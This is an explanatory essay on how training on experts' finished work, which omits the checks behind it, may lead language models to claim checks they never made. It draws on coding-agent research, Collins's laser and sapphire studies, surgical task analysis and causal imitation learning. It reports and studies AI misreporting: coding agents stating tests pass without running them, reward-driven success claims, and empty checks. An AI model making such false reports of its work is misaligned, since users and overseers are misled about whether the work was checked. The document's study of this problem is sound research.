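# Training AI on experts' finished work without the checks behind it

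## What finished expert work leaves out

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI coding tools, learn mostly from text written by people, such as papers, medical reports, proofs and computer code. Much of that text is *finished work*, the report, proof, patch or answer that an expert hands over without a record of how they made it. Experts usually check their work before handing it over. A *check* is an act that could have shown the work to be wrong, such as running a test or looking at an earlier scan, and the finished text usually mentions it at most. A model that learns to write such texts may learn to mention checks without doing them. AI coding tools do sometimes report tests that they never ran, though it is unclear how much of this comes from imitation.

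A programmer changes how an online shop calculates sales tax. She runs the test suite, a collection of small programs that check whether the code does what it should, and two tests fail. One failure comes from a rounding error in her change, the other from a file she forgot to update. She fixes both, runs the suite again, sees no failures and writes "all tests pass" in the change description. She knows this is true because of the second run.

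Suppose an AI company collects her change from a public code repository as training material. It gets the edited code and the description, but not the first run, the two failures or the second run. The same gap exists when an AI system does the programming. A pull request, the package in which a programmer submits a change to a project, holds the changed lines, a description and any later discussion. Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentLogs* that it does not show whether the tests ran or what happened after they failed. *daVinci-Dev* (2026), which presents a method for training coding models, similarly criticizes training data in general for consisting mainly of completed files and accepted changes, and notes that even data that keeps the order of the steps typically keeps only the successful end state.

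A *coding agent*, a model that edits files and runs commands in a loop to complete a software task, leaves a full record of its work called a *transcript*. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) divides a transcript into the user's request, a series of rounds and a closing summary. In each round, the agent writes messages, issues commands and gets results back. If the programmer's work had a transcript like this, only the closing summary and the final code would reach the training set. The result of every command, including both test runs, would be missing.

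Most coding agents leave no public logs, according to *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026), though Richards and colleagues collected 635,886 sessions from one platform that exposes them. Even developers who try to restore the missing process reconstruct far more of it than they observe. The *daVinci-Dev* training data contains 68.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of work reconstructed from finished changes, and 3.1 billion tokens in which an agent ran code and saw the results. Human experts usually leave no transcript at all. A transcript could not capture some of what they do, because it rests on *tacit knowledge*, which a person uses but does not, or cannot, put into words.

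There is some evidence that the missing material matters to a learner. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, treated web text as the compressed result of a longer thought process and tried to reconstruct the thoughts. They had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, write out the background knowledge and reasoning that might lie behind passages of mathematical text, then trained a small model on the passages and thoughts together. It scored 25.4% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, against 5.7% for the same model trained on the raw text. Much of that gain probably doesn't come from restoring the thoughts, since training on step-by-step paraphrases reached 19.4%. The experiment measured problem-solving, and a model could improve at that without becoming more honest about its checks.

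### How a model learns from finished work

*Imitation training* means training a model to produce the text or actions found in examples. The program takes a passage and shows the model the beginning. The model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The program compares these probabilities with the token that really came next and adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly, so that this token would have been more probable. Then it moves on one token and repeats, billions of times. In symbols, training lowers the loss

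$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $p$ is the model's probability for it, given everything before. *Supervised fine-tuning*, the usual form of imitation training for a particular job, applies the same procedure to a smaller set of chosen examples. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, call imitation learning the dominant paradigm for understanding how language models train.

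The formula doesn't account for what the model itself has done. Suppose that 90 of every 100 descriptions attached to changes like the programmer's contain the words "all tests pass", and that nothing else in the examples helps predict which ones. The loss is lowest when the model gives those words a probability of 90%. The people who wrote them had run their tests, but a model that has just written a patch and run nothing will write them about as often, because it is continuing the same kind of text. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, says that training aims at "a plausible continuation of the text, not a true one."

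Imitation can still track the truth. A model predicts each token from the text before it, so if the examples include test output, it can learn to write "all tests pass" after a clean run and something else after two failures. The trouble comes from a *hidden variable*, a fact that the expert could see when acting and the imitator cannot. Here it is the result of the second run. In *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021), which uses another name for imitation training, Leo Gao argued that the imitator in effect guesses such a fact and then acts as confidently as if it had seen it.

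Older chatbots offer a crude example. In *Robots-Dont-Cry*, Gros, Li and Yu (2022) took about 900 short exchanges from nine sources and asked crowdworkers whether a machine could truthfully give each reply. The crowdworkers said no for about 20% of replies from Reddit, a popular source of training data, and for about half of the made-up personal profiles in another common dataset. They judged about a third of the replies from Blender, a chatbot trained on a similar mix of sources, impossible for a machine, but almost every reply in a dataset of restaurant bookings and similar tasks possible. These percentages are rough, since about four people rated each reply and they were imagining a future robot or chatbot, but the pattern is what one would expect if the model copies claims about human lives along with everything else. "All tests pass" is harder to judge than "that movie made me cry" because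 a coding agent can truthfully write it after running the tests, so checking whether it is true requires the transcript.

*Reinforcement learning* trains a model on its own attempts. The model produces an output, a scorer (a person, a program or another model) gives it a number, and training makes higher-scoring outputs more likely. Gao thought this might fix false confidence, because an agent that acts on bad guesses should score lower. He also warned that a flawed score causes its own problems.

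*Outcome supervision* is feedback on the final answer only. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a typical arrangement for coding, in which the agent fixes a bug in an isolated environment and tests then check whether the fix worked and whether it broke anything else. These tests score only the code, so a false sentence in the agent's summary goes unpenalized unless someone scores the summary too. *Process supervision* is feedback on each step that leads to the answer, as when a grader marks every line of a mathematical solution.

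*Distillation* trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It is imitation training with a machine as the expert, and it can leave out as much as training on human experts' work. The outputs may or may not include the expert model's *reasoning trace*, the text it writes before its final answer. Developers combine these methods. *daVinci-Dev* describes the dominant recipe for coding agents as supervised fine-tuning on selected transcripts followed by reinforcement learning. This combination makes it hard to tell afterwards which stage a bad habit came from.

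### Checks omitted, invented and empty

Suppose a coding agent now gets the sales-tax job. It might edit the code and hand it over without running anything or mentioning tests. A careful reader of the summary can at least notice that the agent never claimed to have tested the code.

The model might also run no tests and still write "all tests pass". That is a *false report of a check*, a statement that a check took place when it did not. The report is false even if the patch is flawless and the tests would have passed, and anyone who relies on it lacks a protection they think they have.

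An *empty check* is text or action that looks like checking but has no effect on the result. For example, an agent runs a test command that finds no test files and carries on, or it writes "let me double-check" in its reasoning trace and then gives the answer it would have given anyway. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) argue in *State over Tokens* that a phrase like "I need to reconsider this approach" may play a quite different role in the model's computation than its English meaning suggests.

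Missing checks, false reports of checks, and empty checks require different evidence, which is easy to overlook when all three are called "hallucination". A transcript is enough to show that a check is missing. Establishing a false report requires comparing the transcript with the summary. An empty check can look perfect in both, so finding one usually takes an experiment in which someone plants an error that the check ought to catch and sees whether the final answer changes. The remedies also differ. For example, a model that learned never to mention tests would make no false reports about them, but it would still skip as many tests as before.

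### The imitation hypothesis and its rivals

According to the imitation hypothesis, a model reports checks it never made because its training examples include experts' reports of real checks but not the checks themselves or their results. The model learns to produce these reports from other cues, such as the kind of task and the usual structure of the document, and continues to produce them when no check has happened.

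Research on factual errors gives this some indirect support. According to *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), Gekhman and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuning a model on facts it did not already know may make it hallucinate more about things it knew before, once it has learned the new facts. This may be because the model learns to assert things it has no basis for. But this research concerns facts about the world, and showing that the same happens with a model's claims about its own actions would take separate evidence.

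A rival explanation is that training gave higher scores to outputs that looked successful. Ryan Greenblatt makes a similar argument in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026). He calls the pattern "apparent-success-seeking" and suspects that it comes mainly from how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning. Training can have this effect. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, cite a model trained to predict what a computer would return to an agent. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from an AI judge without changing its accuracy. But in another experiment they cite, a fixed persuasive reply with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons.

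The model may also be unable to see its own earlier work. Levy and colleagues compare a language model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add one word each time. Only the words on the board carry over, and they may not record the calculations that produced them. If asked how they reached the answer, the person can do little more than read the board and guess.

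Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a real example. Researchers looked inside the company's model Claude while it added 36 and 59. One path of computation estimated the rough size of the sum and another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide. On that reading, Claude has poor knowledge of its own computation, so it guesses at its method by imitating those explanations. In a harder case, the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have run a calculation of which the researchers found no trace. The calculation may still have happened, because their method captures only a fraction of the model's computation.

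The least sinister possibility is that the agent honestly misreads a real result. It runs only the tax module's tests, sees them pass, and writes "all tests pass" as if it had run the whole suite. Yang and colleagues found that overstated claims of success sometimes come with real edits and passing checks.

The four explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | False reports should be common when | They should become rarer when |
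|---|---|---|
| Imitation | examples mention checks without showing them, even if no reinforcement learning has taken place | examples include the checks and their results, or drop the mention |
| Reward for looking successful | the scorer reads the report but cannot verify it; they should increase as reinforcement learning goes on | the scorer compares the report with the transcript |
| No view of earlier work | the claim concerns internal computation, or actions no longer in the text the model can read | the full record is in front of the model |
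| Honest mistake | the check ran but its output was partial or confusing | the output is clear and complete |

The direction of a model's errors also helps identify their cause. A model that merely misreads test output should sometimes report a failure when everything passed. If the errors come from imitation, they should lean towards reporting success, because finished work rarely ends with "two tests still fail". Errors that come from reward should lean the same way, because such an ending tends to score badly. Lack of access to earlier work is no reason by itself to expect errors in either direction.

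Suppose a coding agent writes "all tests pass" when its complete transcript is in view and contains no test command. This counts against two of these explanations, because the model could have checked the transcript and there was no test output to misread. Imitation and reward are harder to distinguish, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model already produces at least occasionally. The model might learn the sentence through imitation, and reward might then make it frequent. A rise in false reports during reinforcement learning would therefore not rule out imitation as a cause. The better test is to train two copies of a model on the same examples, with mentions of unseen checks removed from one set, and compare the copies before reinforcement learning begins.

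Reasoning traces are another kind of evidence. Halstead and Westover, writing about o3-mini, an OpenAI model that produces such traces, note that when a model does not produce them, it can be unclear whether a false claim of success comes from hallucination, a bias towards pleasing the user or deliberate deception. A line in the trace such as "I can't run this, so I'll make up a plausible output" would be strong evidence against an honest mistake. The absence of such a line is much weaker evidence for one because, as Levy and colleagues point out, the written words need not record the computation.

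## Lasers, sapphire and surgery: what experts cannot or do not write down

Scientists had trouble learning from each other's finished work long before anyone trained a language model on it. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser. He found nobody who had built one from written accounts alone.

### The TEA laser

The Transversely Excited Atmospheric Pressure CO2 laser, or TEA laser, sends an electrical discharge through gas at ordinary air pressure. The discharge has to spread evenly, but at that pressure the current tends to jump across in a single arc. A Canadian defense laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, solved this in 1968 with pulses too short for an arc to form, and announced the device in early 1970. Anyone who had built the simplest version could put together another in a few days.

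In the summer of 1971 Collins located seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were building one. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at five laboratories in North America. Several groups had tried to build the laser using only written sources, including unpublished internal reports, and had failed. Collins didn't conclude that this was impossible, since a laboratory might always reinvent the device. A member of Origin told him that a published article is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough to let anyone else do it.

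Some of the gaps were deliberate. The universities saw each other as competitors, and a scientist could answer a visitor's questions truthfully without volunteering anything else. But the builders also left things out because they didn't know they mattered. Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* gives an example. The circuit diagram correctly showed a large capacitor connected to the laser's top electrode, but circuit diagrams don't show how long the wires are. Someone working from the diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench and run a wire up to the electrode. The wire was then too long, which gave it too much inductance (opposition to sudden changes in current), and the laser didn't work. Someone who had visited a working laboratory would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

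Written detail could also make the job look harder than it was. For one model, the source laboratory supplied equations for the electrodes' shape and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make. Another British laboratory filed them roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminum banister rail, and both lasers worked.

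Every laboratory that succeeded, apart from Origin, had learned from people who already had a working laser. They learned through visits and phone calls, or by having someone work at the other laboratory for a while. A first visit often wasn't enough, partly because the hosts didn't fully understand their own device. One of the developers said he had four conflicting theories of how it worked. People who had all the details but had never built a TEA laser could not pass on the skill. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from someone like that, and both failed.

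### The ringing crystal

Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, later followed physicists who were trying to repeat a measurement. The quality factor, or Q, of a material indicates how long it rings when struck. If a crystal vibrates $f$ times a second and the vibration has size $A_0$ at the start, its size after $t$ seconds is

$$A(t) = A_0 \, e^{-\pi f t / Q}$$

so a higher Q means a slower decay. Physicists who were designing gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q, because these add less noise to the signal. For about 20 years, Vladimir Braginsky's team at Moscow State University had been reporting Qs of up to $4 \times 10^8$ for sapphire. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match this, and until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow got above about $5 \times 10^7$. The crystals vibrated about 40,000 times a second,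 so by the formula the vibration should take about 37 minutes to fall by half at the Moscow figure and less than five minutes at the best Western one.

To measure Q, the experimenter hangs the crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing with an electric field and watches the vibration die away. Friction in the thread or its clamp drains energy and makes Q look lower than it is. Members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov came back in the summer of 1999, and after another week of work the group measured a Q above $10^8$. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

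Part of what Glasgow learned was technique. Checkhov hung his crystals on very short threads, so he wasted fewer attempts, and used fine silk where Glasgow had used steel piano wire. He greased the silk with lard or by running it across the bridge of his nose. A book by Braginsky and two colleagues had already mentioned that a fatty film such as pork fat is important. One of its diagrams also shows a short thread, but Collins notes that a reader could easily take the diagram as schematic. The book could not convey how much grease to use. After one slightly disappointing run, a Glasgow physicist looked at the band of grease on the crystal and judged that there had been too little, but could only describe the judgment as "a feel for what's enough and what's too much."

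The leader of the Glasgow group thought the main lesson of Checkhov's visits was patience. Before the visits, the group was tempted to accept a value of Q if several runs in a morning gave the same one. Checkhov would spend days changing the setup by tiny amounts before he believed such a result, to check whether it came from the crystal or from the way it was hung. Readers can't tell from a published value of Q whether anyone has done this.

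Collins suggested that scientists publish some of this missing history. A paper might report that the first success took 17 months and about 165 runs, and that a new sample now takes around seven. Someone who fails 20 times would then know whether to keep going. Collins conceded that the conventions of scientific writing would make such an admission look like weakness, which is presumably one reason finished work so rarely contains it.

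### What could go on paper

The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea that scientists have tacit knowledge and discussed it at length in his 1958 book *Personal Knowledge*. Collins defined it for laboratory work as what scientists can pass on through personal contact but have not put, or cannot put, into formulas, diagrams or instructions. That definition covers some things that an author could easily write down, so he divided it into five kinds:

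- *Concealed knowledge* is what the expert keeps back or a journal has no room for.
- *Mismatched salience* means that the expert doesn't realize what the learner needs to hear, and the learner doesn't know what to ask. The capacitor wire seems to fit here.
- *Ostensive knowledge* is what someone can show or point to but words and pictures don't convey, such as the right amount of grease.
- *Unrecognized knowledge* is a habit that matters without either person noticing. Once someone notices it, they can write it down.
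- *Uncognized or uncognizable knowledge* is what people do without knowing how, like forming an acceptable sentence in their native language.

An author who knew what readers lacked could write down most of the first two kinds, and the fourth as the science matured. The third and fifth are harder, and Collins left open whether anyone will ever be able to spell out the fifth. According to a review by Taber, Collins argued in his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* that a very significant form of tacit knowledge belongs to society as a whole, and that individuals draw on it.

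The kinds of unwritten knowledge that matter most for missing checks are the ones experts could more easily write down. They could describe a second test run or an afternoon of repeated measurements, but they leave these out because the reader wants the result, or because they don't think of the checks as part of it.

The laser and sapphire studies give no evidence that a learner will fabricate the missing checks. The laboratories knew they had failed, because the laser didn't work or the Q stayed low, and Collins doesn't describe anyone announcing a working laser that they didn't have. Glasgow risked honestly reporting a Q that was too low. A language model trained on the same papers would be in a different position, because imitation training rewards it for predicting the text of a laser paper, whether or not a laser works.

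A reader who has only the text is also in a weak position. A falsely high Q is hard to get by accident, but Collins points out that cheating would have been very easy, for example by putting a false time scale on the chart. The Glasgow physicists came to trust the Moscow figures before they had seen any high readings, because they had watched how carefully the Russians worked. Their trust survived a mistake. Checkhov had left them a piece of sapphire that he said had a high Q, and they spent three weeks failing to confirm it. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that this piece wasn't as good as he had said.

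### How much surgeons leave out

Researchers have tried several times to measure what surgeons leave out when they describe what they are doing, since trainees learn partly from these descriptions. The usual method is *cognitive task analysis*, a structured interview in which the interviewer takes an expert through a task and asks what they decided at each point and why. Researchers can then compare the answers with what the expert said unprompted.

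Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three colorectal surgeons, all recognized in their department as outstanding teachers, while they taught a colonoscopy. The researchers told them to think out loud and be as thorough as possible. Interviews afterwards produced a checklist of 26 steps and a list of 16 decisions (the paper sometimes gives 14, but the list itself has 16, which also fits the percentages better). Many of the decisions are checks, such as judging whether the bowel is clean enough or how hard one can push without doing harm.

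*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) applied a similar method to the cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens the airway through the front of the neck. It again filmed three experts, but used three more surgeons to help compile the full list of steps. Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, asked ten trauma surgeons to describe how to insert a shunt, a temporary tube, into the artery of the thigh. Nine described it without a structured interview, five of them with instruments and visual aids to hand, and the tenth described it in a structured interview. Yeung, McMillan and colleagues (2017), in *Developing Cognitive Task Analysis–based Educational Videos for Basic Surgical Skills*, studied simpler skills, such as stitching and splinting a hand, with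 three surgeons for each.

| Study | Task | Decisions omitted | Other omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sullivan and colleagues | Colonoscopy | 57% to 75% | 50% to 74% of steps lacked an account of how to do them |
| Clark and colleagues | Artery shunt | nearly 70%, when unaided | – |
| *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* | Emergency airway | 73% | 51% of actions, 71% of items of clinical knowledge |
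| Yeung and colleagues | Basic plastic surgery skills | – | 27% to 40% of all steps |

Yates, Feldon and Clark, in *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*, give a general figure of about 70% for the decisions experts leave out. The surgical results are similar, but they come from a handful of surgeons, and the exact percentages depend heavily on who writes the list of steps. Sullivan and colleagues built theirs from interviews with the same three surgeons whose teaching they then scored, with one analyst and no independent standard. Yeung and colleagues found that only 30% to 48% of the steps for any skill were common to all three surgeons, so a step may be missing from a surgeon's account because that surgeon never takes it. Still, the surgeons in the colonoscopy study were trying to be complete, so it seems safe to say that experts leave out a lot even when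 they try not to.

Structured questioning draws out more of what experts know, but not all of it. In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations*, the surgeons described 44% of the steps on their own and 66% under structured questioning. Sullivan and colleagues also cite an estimate that capturing one hour of focused expertise takes 30 to 35 hours of work. Feldon and Stowe, in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*, note that teaching based on these interviews consistently beats experts' unaided explanations, but that earlier comparisons had changed the design of the lessons along with their content. It is therefore not entirely clear that the more complete account is what helps learners.

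### When experts explain themselves

Sullivan and colleagues think that the surgeons had lost access to many of their decisions. After years of practice, an expert performs a skill largely without conscious attention and can no longer list its parts. An expert describing such a skill might leave a gap or fill it with something plausible.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) collected evidence that people often explain their behavior without knowing its real causes. In one of their own studies, they laid out four identical pairs of stockings in a shop and asked 52 passersby which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

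They also described a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. One difficult solution was to fasten a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord in motion, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint when he questioned them afterwards. Maier had also established that another hint, twirling a weight on a cord, was useless. Some people saw the useless hint before the real one, and all of them said the useless hint had helped and the real one hadn't.

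Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people mostly explain their own thinking by asking themselves what would plausibly have caused such a choice, not by looking inward. Their explanations are right when the plausible cause happens to be the real one. Claude's account of adding 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 resembles this, but that doesn't show that the same process produced both.

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that the accuracy of a report depends heavily on what people are asked and when. In their model, people can report what they are attending to at the moment because it is in short-term memory. If they are asked later about something they never attended to, they have to infer an answer, and these inferences produce the errors. Most of the inconsistent reports they reviewed came from questions asked after the event. What people said while thinking aloud during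 a task matched their behavior much more closely. In one card-sorting experiment, people said where they would put each card before placing it, and they did something else in only 11 of 34,408 trials. Ericsson and Simon also pointed to a neglected detail in Maier's results. The people who failed to mention the hint had described the solution as arriving in a single step, while everyone who described more than one step reported the hint.

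The two papers disagree less than they first seem to. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to, and Ericsson and Simon accepted that thinking aloud leaves things out. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's remark that a think-aloud record is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains." People recognize a face without noticing the features they used, and they tend to fall silent when a task gets hard. With practice, they may also lose the ability to put into words what they could describe as novices. The colonoscopy results fit this well, since the surgeons left out most of their decisions even while thinking aloud.

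So if a surgeon thinking aloud says that she is checking the patient's breathing, she very probably is, though she may also check it without saying so. Explanations given afterwards are less reliable, even about what they do mention. Feldon (2010), in *Do psychology researchers tell it like it is?*, gave researchers a simulated experiment to design and data to analyze, and found that their explanations of how they had solved the problems were largely inaccurate. They were inaccurate more often when the work involved more abstract thinking, such as assessing a situation.

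### Recording the work

An AI developer could try to capture the missing checks by recording experts as they work, and this should mostly succeed for actions. A screen recording of the programmer working on the sales-tax change would show both test runs and the two failures. A camera in Glasgow would have recorded the length of the thread and the days of repeated runs. Recordings would also include false starts, much like the written-out searches researchers have used to train models to solve number puzzles.

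Perceptual judgments are harder to capture. A video might show the band of grease on the crystal, but not which feature of the band made the physicist think there was too little. A log might show that a radiologist opened an earlier scan, but not what she saw when she compared the two. Asking the expert may not help, because people can recognize something without knowing how they did it. A model might learn to make the judgment on its own by matching the look of the grease to the Q that followed, but it would need enough recordings that include both what the expert saw and how things turned out.

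Recording and questioning can be combined. *Dissecting cardiac surgery* (2021) showed nine experts, including surgeons and anesthesiologists, video clips of heart bypass operations and interviewed them about what goes on in the mind at each stage. It identified 137 distinct mental processes. The clips probably make the experts' memories more specific, but the experts are still describing their thinking after the event.

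Software development already produces recordings on a large scale, such as the coding-agent sessions that Richards and colleagues collected. But these recordings capture little of the developer beyond what she types. If she reads the changed lines and decides that the rounding now looks right, the transcript will not contain that check unless she mentions it.

Asking experts to write down afterwards how they had checked their work would be cheaper, and it would recover the checks they remember, such as running a test or opening a scan. But if Nisbett and Wilson are even partly right, the experts would fill some gaps in their memory with checks that a careful person would plausibly have made. The training examples would then contain false reports written by honest people, and a model that copied them accurately could learn to report checks it had not made.

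## A box with a prize: imitating someone who knows what you cannot see

Even truthful examples can mislead an imitator if the expert who produced them knew something the imitator doesn't. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) works through a simple case. One of two closed boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The imitator has many records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but it has to choose without knowing where the prize is.

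Let $\Theta$ be the number of the box with the prize and $A$ the number of the box that someone opens. If the imitator watches the expert open box 1, it can work out where the prize is with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\Theta=1 \mid A=1) = \frac{P(A=1 \mid \Theta=1)\,P(\Theta=1)}{P(A=1)} = \frac{1 \times \frac12}{\frac12} = 1$$

So $P(\text{prize} \mid A=1)$ is also 1. This is correct, because the expert never opens the wrong box.

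Now the imitator takes a turn. The expert opened each box half the time, so the imitator picks one at random, say box 1. If it puts its own choice into the same formula, it becomes certain that box 1 holds the prize. It would have been just as certain about box 2 if it had picked that one, but half the time the box it picks holds a frog.

The expert's choice was evidence about the prize because it depended on where the prize was. The imitator's choice didn't. Statisticians mark this difference with the *do-operator*. The expression $P(\text{prize} \mid do(A=1))$ means the chance of a prize if someone opens box 1 for reasons that have nothing to do with what is inside. Such a choice is an *intervention*. It gives no information about where the prize is, so both arrangements keep their original probability of one half:

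$$P(\text{prize} \mid do(A=1)) = P(\Theta=1) \times 1 + P(\Theta=2) \times 0 = \tfrac12$$

As a remedy, Ortega and colleagues propose treating everything the imitator has done as an intervention and everything it has observed as ordinary evidence. As they put it, "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects."

This only works if one knows the causal structure. Suppose instead that after someone chooses a box, a host puts the prize in it. The records would look the same, since the chosen box always contains the prize, so one can't tell from them alone which game produced them. But in this game the imitator's choice decides where the prize goes, so the right answer is 1.

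### Repeated choices

The mistake can get worse when the imitator chooses many times. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knew which machine was best but played it only 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. The imitator didn't know which was best and played 20 rounds per run. In three runs it treated its past choices as evidence of which machine was best, and it settled on the best machine once and on a bad one twice. In three more runs it treated them as interventions, and by the last five rounds it was playing the best machine almost every time.

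In one of the bad runs, the imitator played machine 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds, although it won only five times in all. It kept playing machine 3 despite losing because it counted its own plays as an expert's. An expert is six times as likely to play machine 3 if it is the best one (60% against 10%), while a loss on machine 3 is only a third as likely if it is the best one (25% against 75%). The imitator multiplies these two ratios, so each time it plays machine 3 and loses, it doubles the odds that machine 3 is better than any particular other machine.

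Language models can make the same error, because a model predicts each word partly from the words it has already written. If it writes "all tests pass", it tends to continue as an expert would after that sentence, perhaps by recommending that the change go live today. But the model's sentence may be no evidence that the code works, even though the same sentence from an expert would be good evidence.

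Ortega and colleagues suggest training a model out of this by letting it make its own choices and having the expert, who knows the hidden fact, show each time what they would have done. Training makes the expert's choice more probable, but the sequence continues from the model's own choice, so the model has no reason to learn that its choices reveal anything about the hidden fact. This method needs an expert available throughout training. Ortega and colleagues considered the problem open when there is only a fixed set of recordings. If the model chooses differently from the recorded expert, the recording doesn't include what would have happened next, and another recording that starts with the model's choice may come from a case where the hidden fact was different.

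*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns from people who have heard the weather forecast and slow down when it warns of ice, even if they can't see any. The car has no forecast, and it may conclude from its own high speed that there is no ice. The paper's method lets the imitator explore, trains a second model to infer the hidden fact from how the world responds, and uses that model to interpret the expert's recordings. The paper also proves that recordings alone can be enough, but the proof assumes infinitely many recordings of infinite length. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) notes that without further assumptions it is generally impossible to recover the expert's way of acting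 from recordings. This is a problem for training on finished work, which is a fixed set of recordings with most of the observations missing.

### Ninety-five reports of tests

An invented example with round numbers shows what this could mean for checks. Experts submit 100 changes to a program, and in 95 of them they write "tests pass". They always write this after a real test run in which every test passed. A model learns from these submissions but has no terminal, so it can't run anything. It copies the 95% rate, but only 60% of its patches would pass the tests. If its claims don't track which patches work, 100 of its submissions look like this:

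| | Patch would pass | Patch would fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With "tests pass" | 57 | 38 | 95 |
| Without it | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Of the 95 claims, 57 are right about the patch by luck and 38 are wrong. All 95 falsely report a check, because no tests were run. A reader used to the experts will take "tests pass" to mean that the patch certainly passes, but this model's patches have a 60% chance of passing whether or not they come with those words.

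Being able to tell good patches from bad ones would not help the model much. Even with perfect judgment, it would still make 95 claims but have only 60 good patches, so at least 35 of the claims would be wrong. Becoming a better programmer would help more, but the model would still be inventing the test runs it reported.

Treating the claim as an intervention would fix only part of this. The model would no longer count its own "tests pass" as evidence that the patch works, so it might be less likely to recommend a release, but it would still write "tests pass". In the box problem, the corrected imitator still opens a box at random, which is reasonable because it then sees what is inside. But a claim in a report may go unchecked until something has gone wrong.

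Ortega and colleagues point out that the corrected imitator acts as if it had first drawn a guess about the hidden fact and then done what the expert would do if the guess were true. This is close to Leo Gao's account of ordinary imitation in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. Gao added that a model with less common sense than the expert will still ask questions as seldom as the expert does. Developers could try to put everything the expert knew into the prompt, but Gao thought this impractical, and the model's output would not show that they had left something out.

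### Facts the model doesn't know

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument about facts in a 2023 talk that the news site The Decoder reported on. Suppose the fine-tuning examples include a question about the genre of *Star Wars*, with the answer "Sci-Fi". If the model has already learned this fact, the example trains it to state facts it has learned. But if the examples also include a question about the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the model has never encountered that title, the correct answer "Solo" trains it to answer even when it lacks the fact. The people who write the examples usually can't prevent this, because they don't know which facts the model has learned.

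Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this kind of explanation on Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta. They measured how unfamiliar each question was by how badly the model did on it before fine-tuning. In one multiple-choice experiment, half the unfamiliar training questions had the answer B and half had the answer C. After training, the model favored the right letter on new questions that were familiar, but its predictions drifted towards half B and half C as the questions became less familiar. When the answers in the training examples were spread evenly over all four letters, its predictions drifted towards an even spread. The 95% rate in the invented example arises in the same way, except that the model lacks a test result rather than a fact.

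Training can also deliberately change how a model responds to unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues trained models on short trivia questions. When all the training examples gave correct answers, the model made up wrong answers more often as questions became less familiar. When the unfamiliar examples were instead answered "I don't know", the model gave that answer more often as questions became less familiar. A third model was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but placed at random, and it gave that answer about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. Training examples therefore need to admit ignorance where the model is ignorant, which is not necessarily where the expert was.

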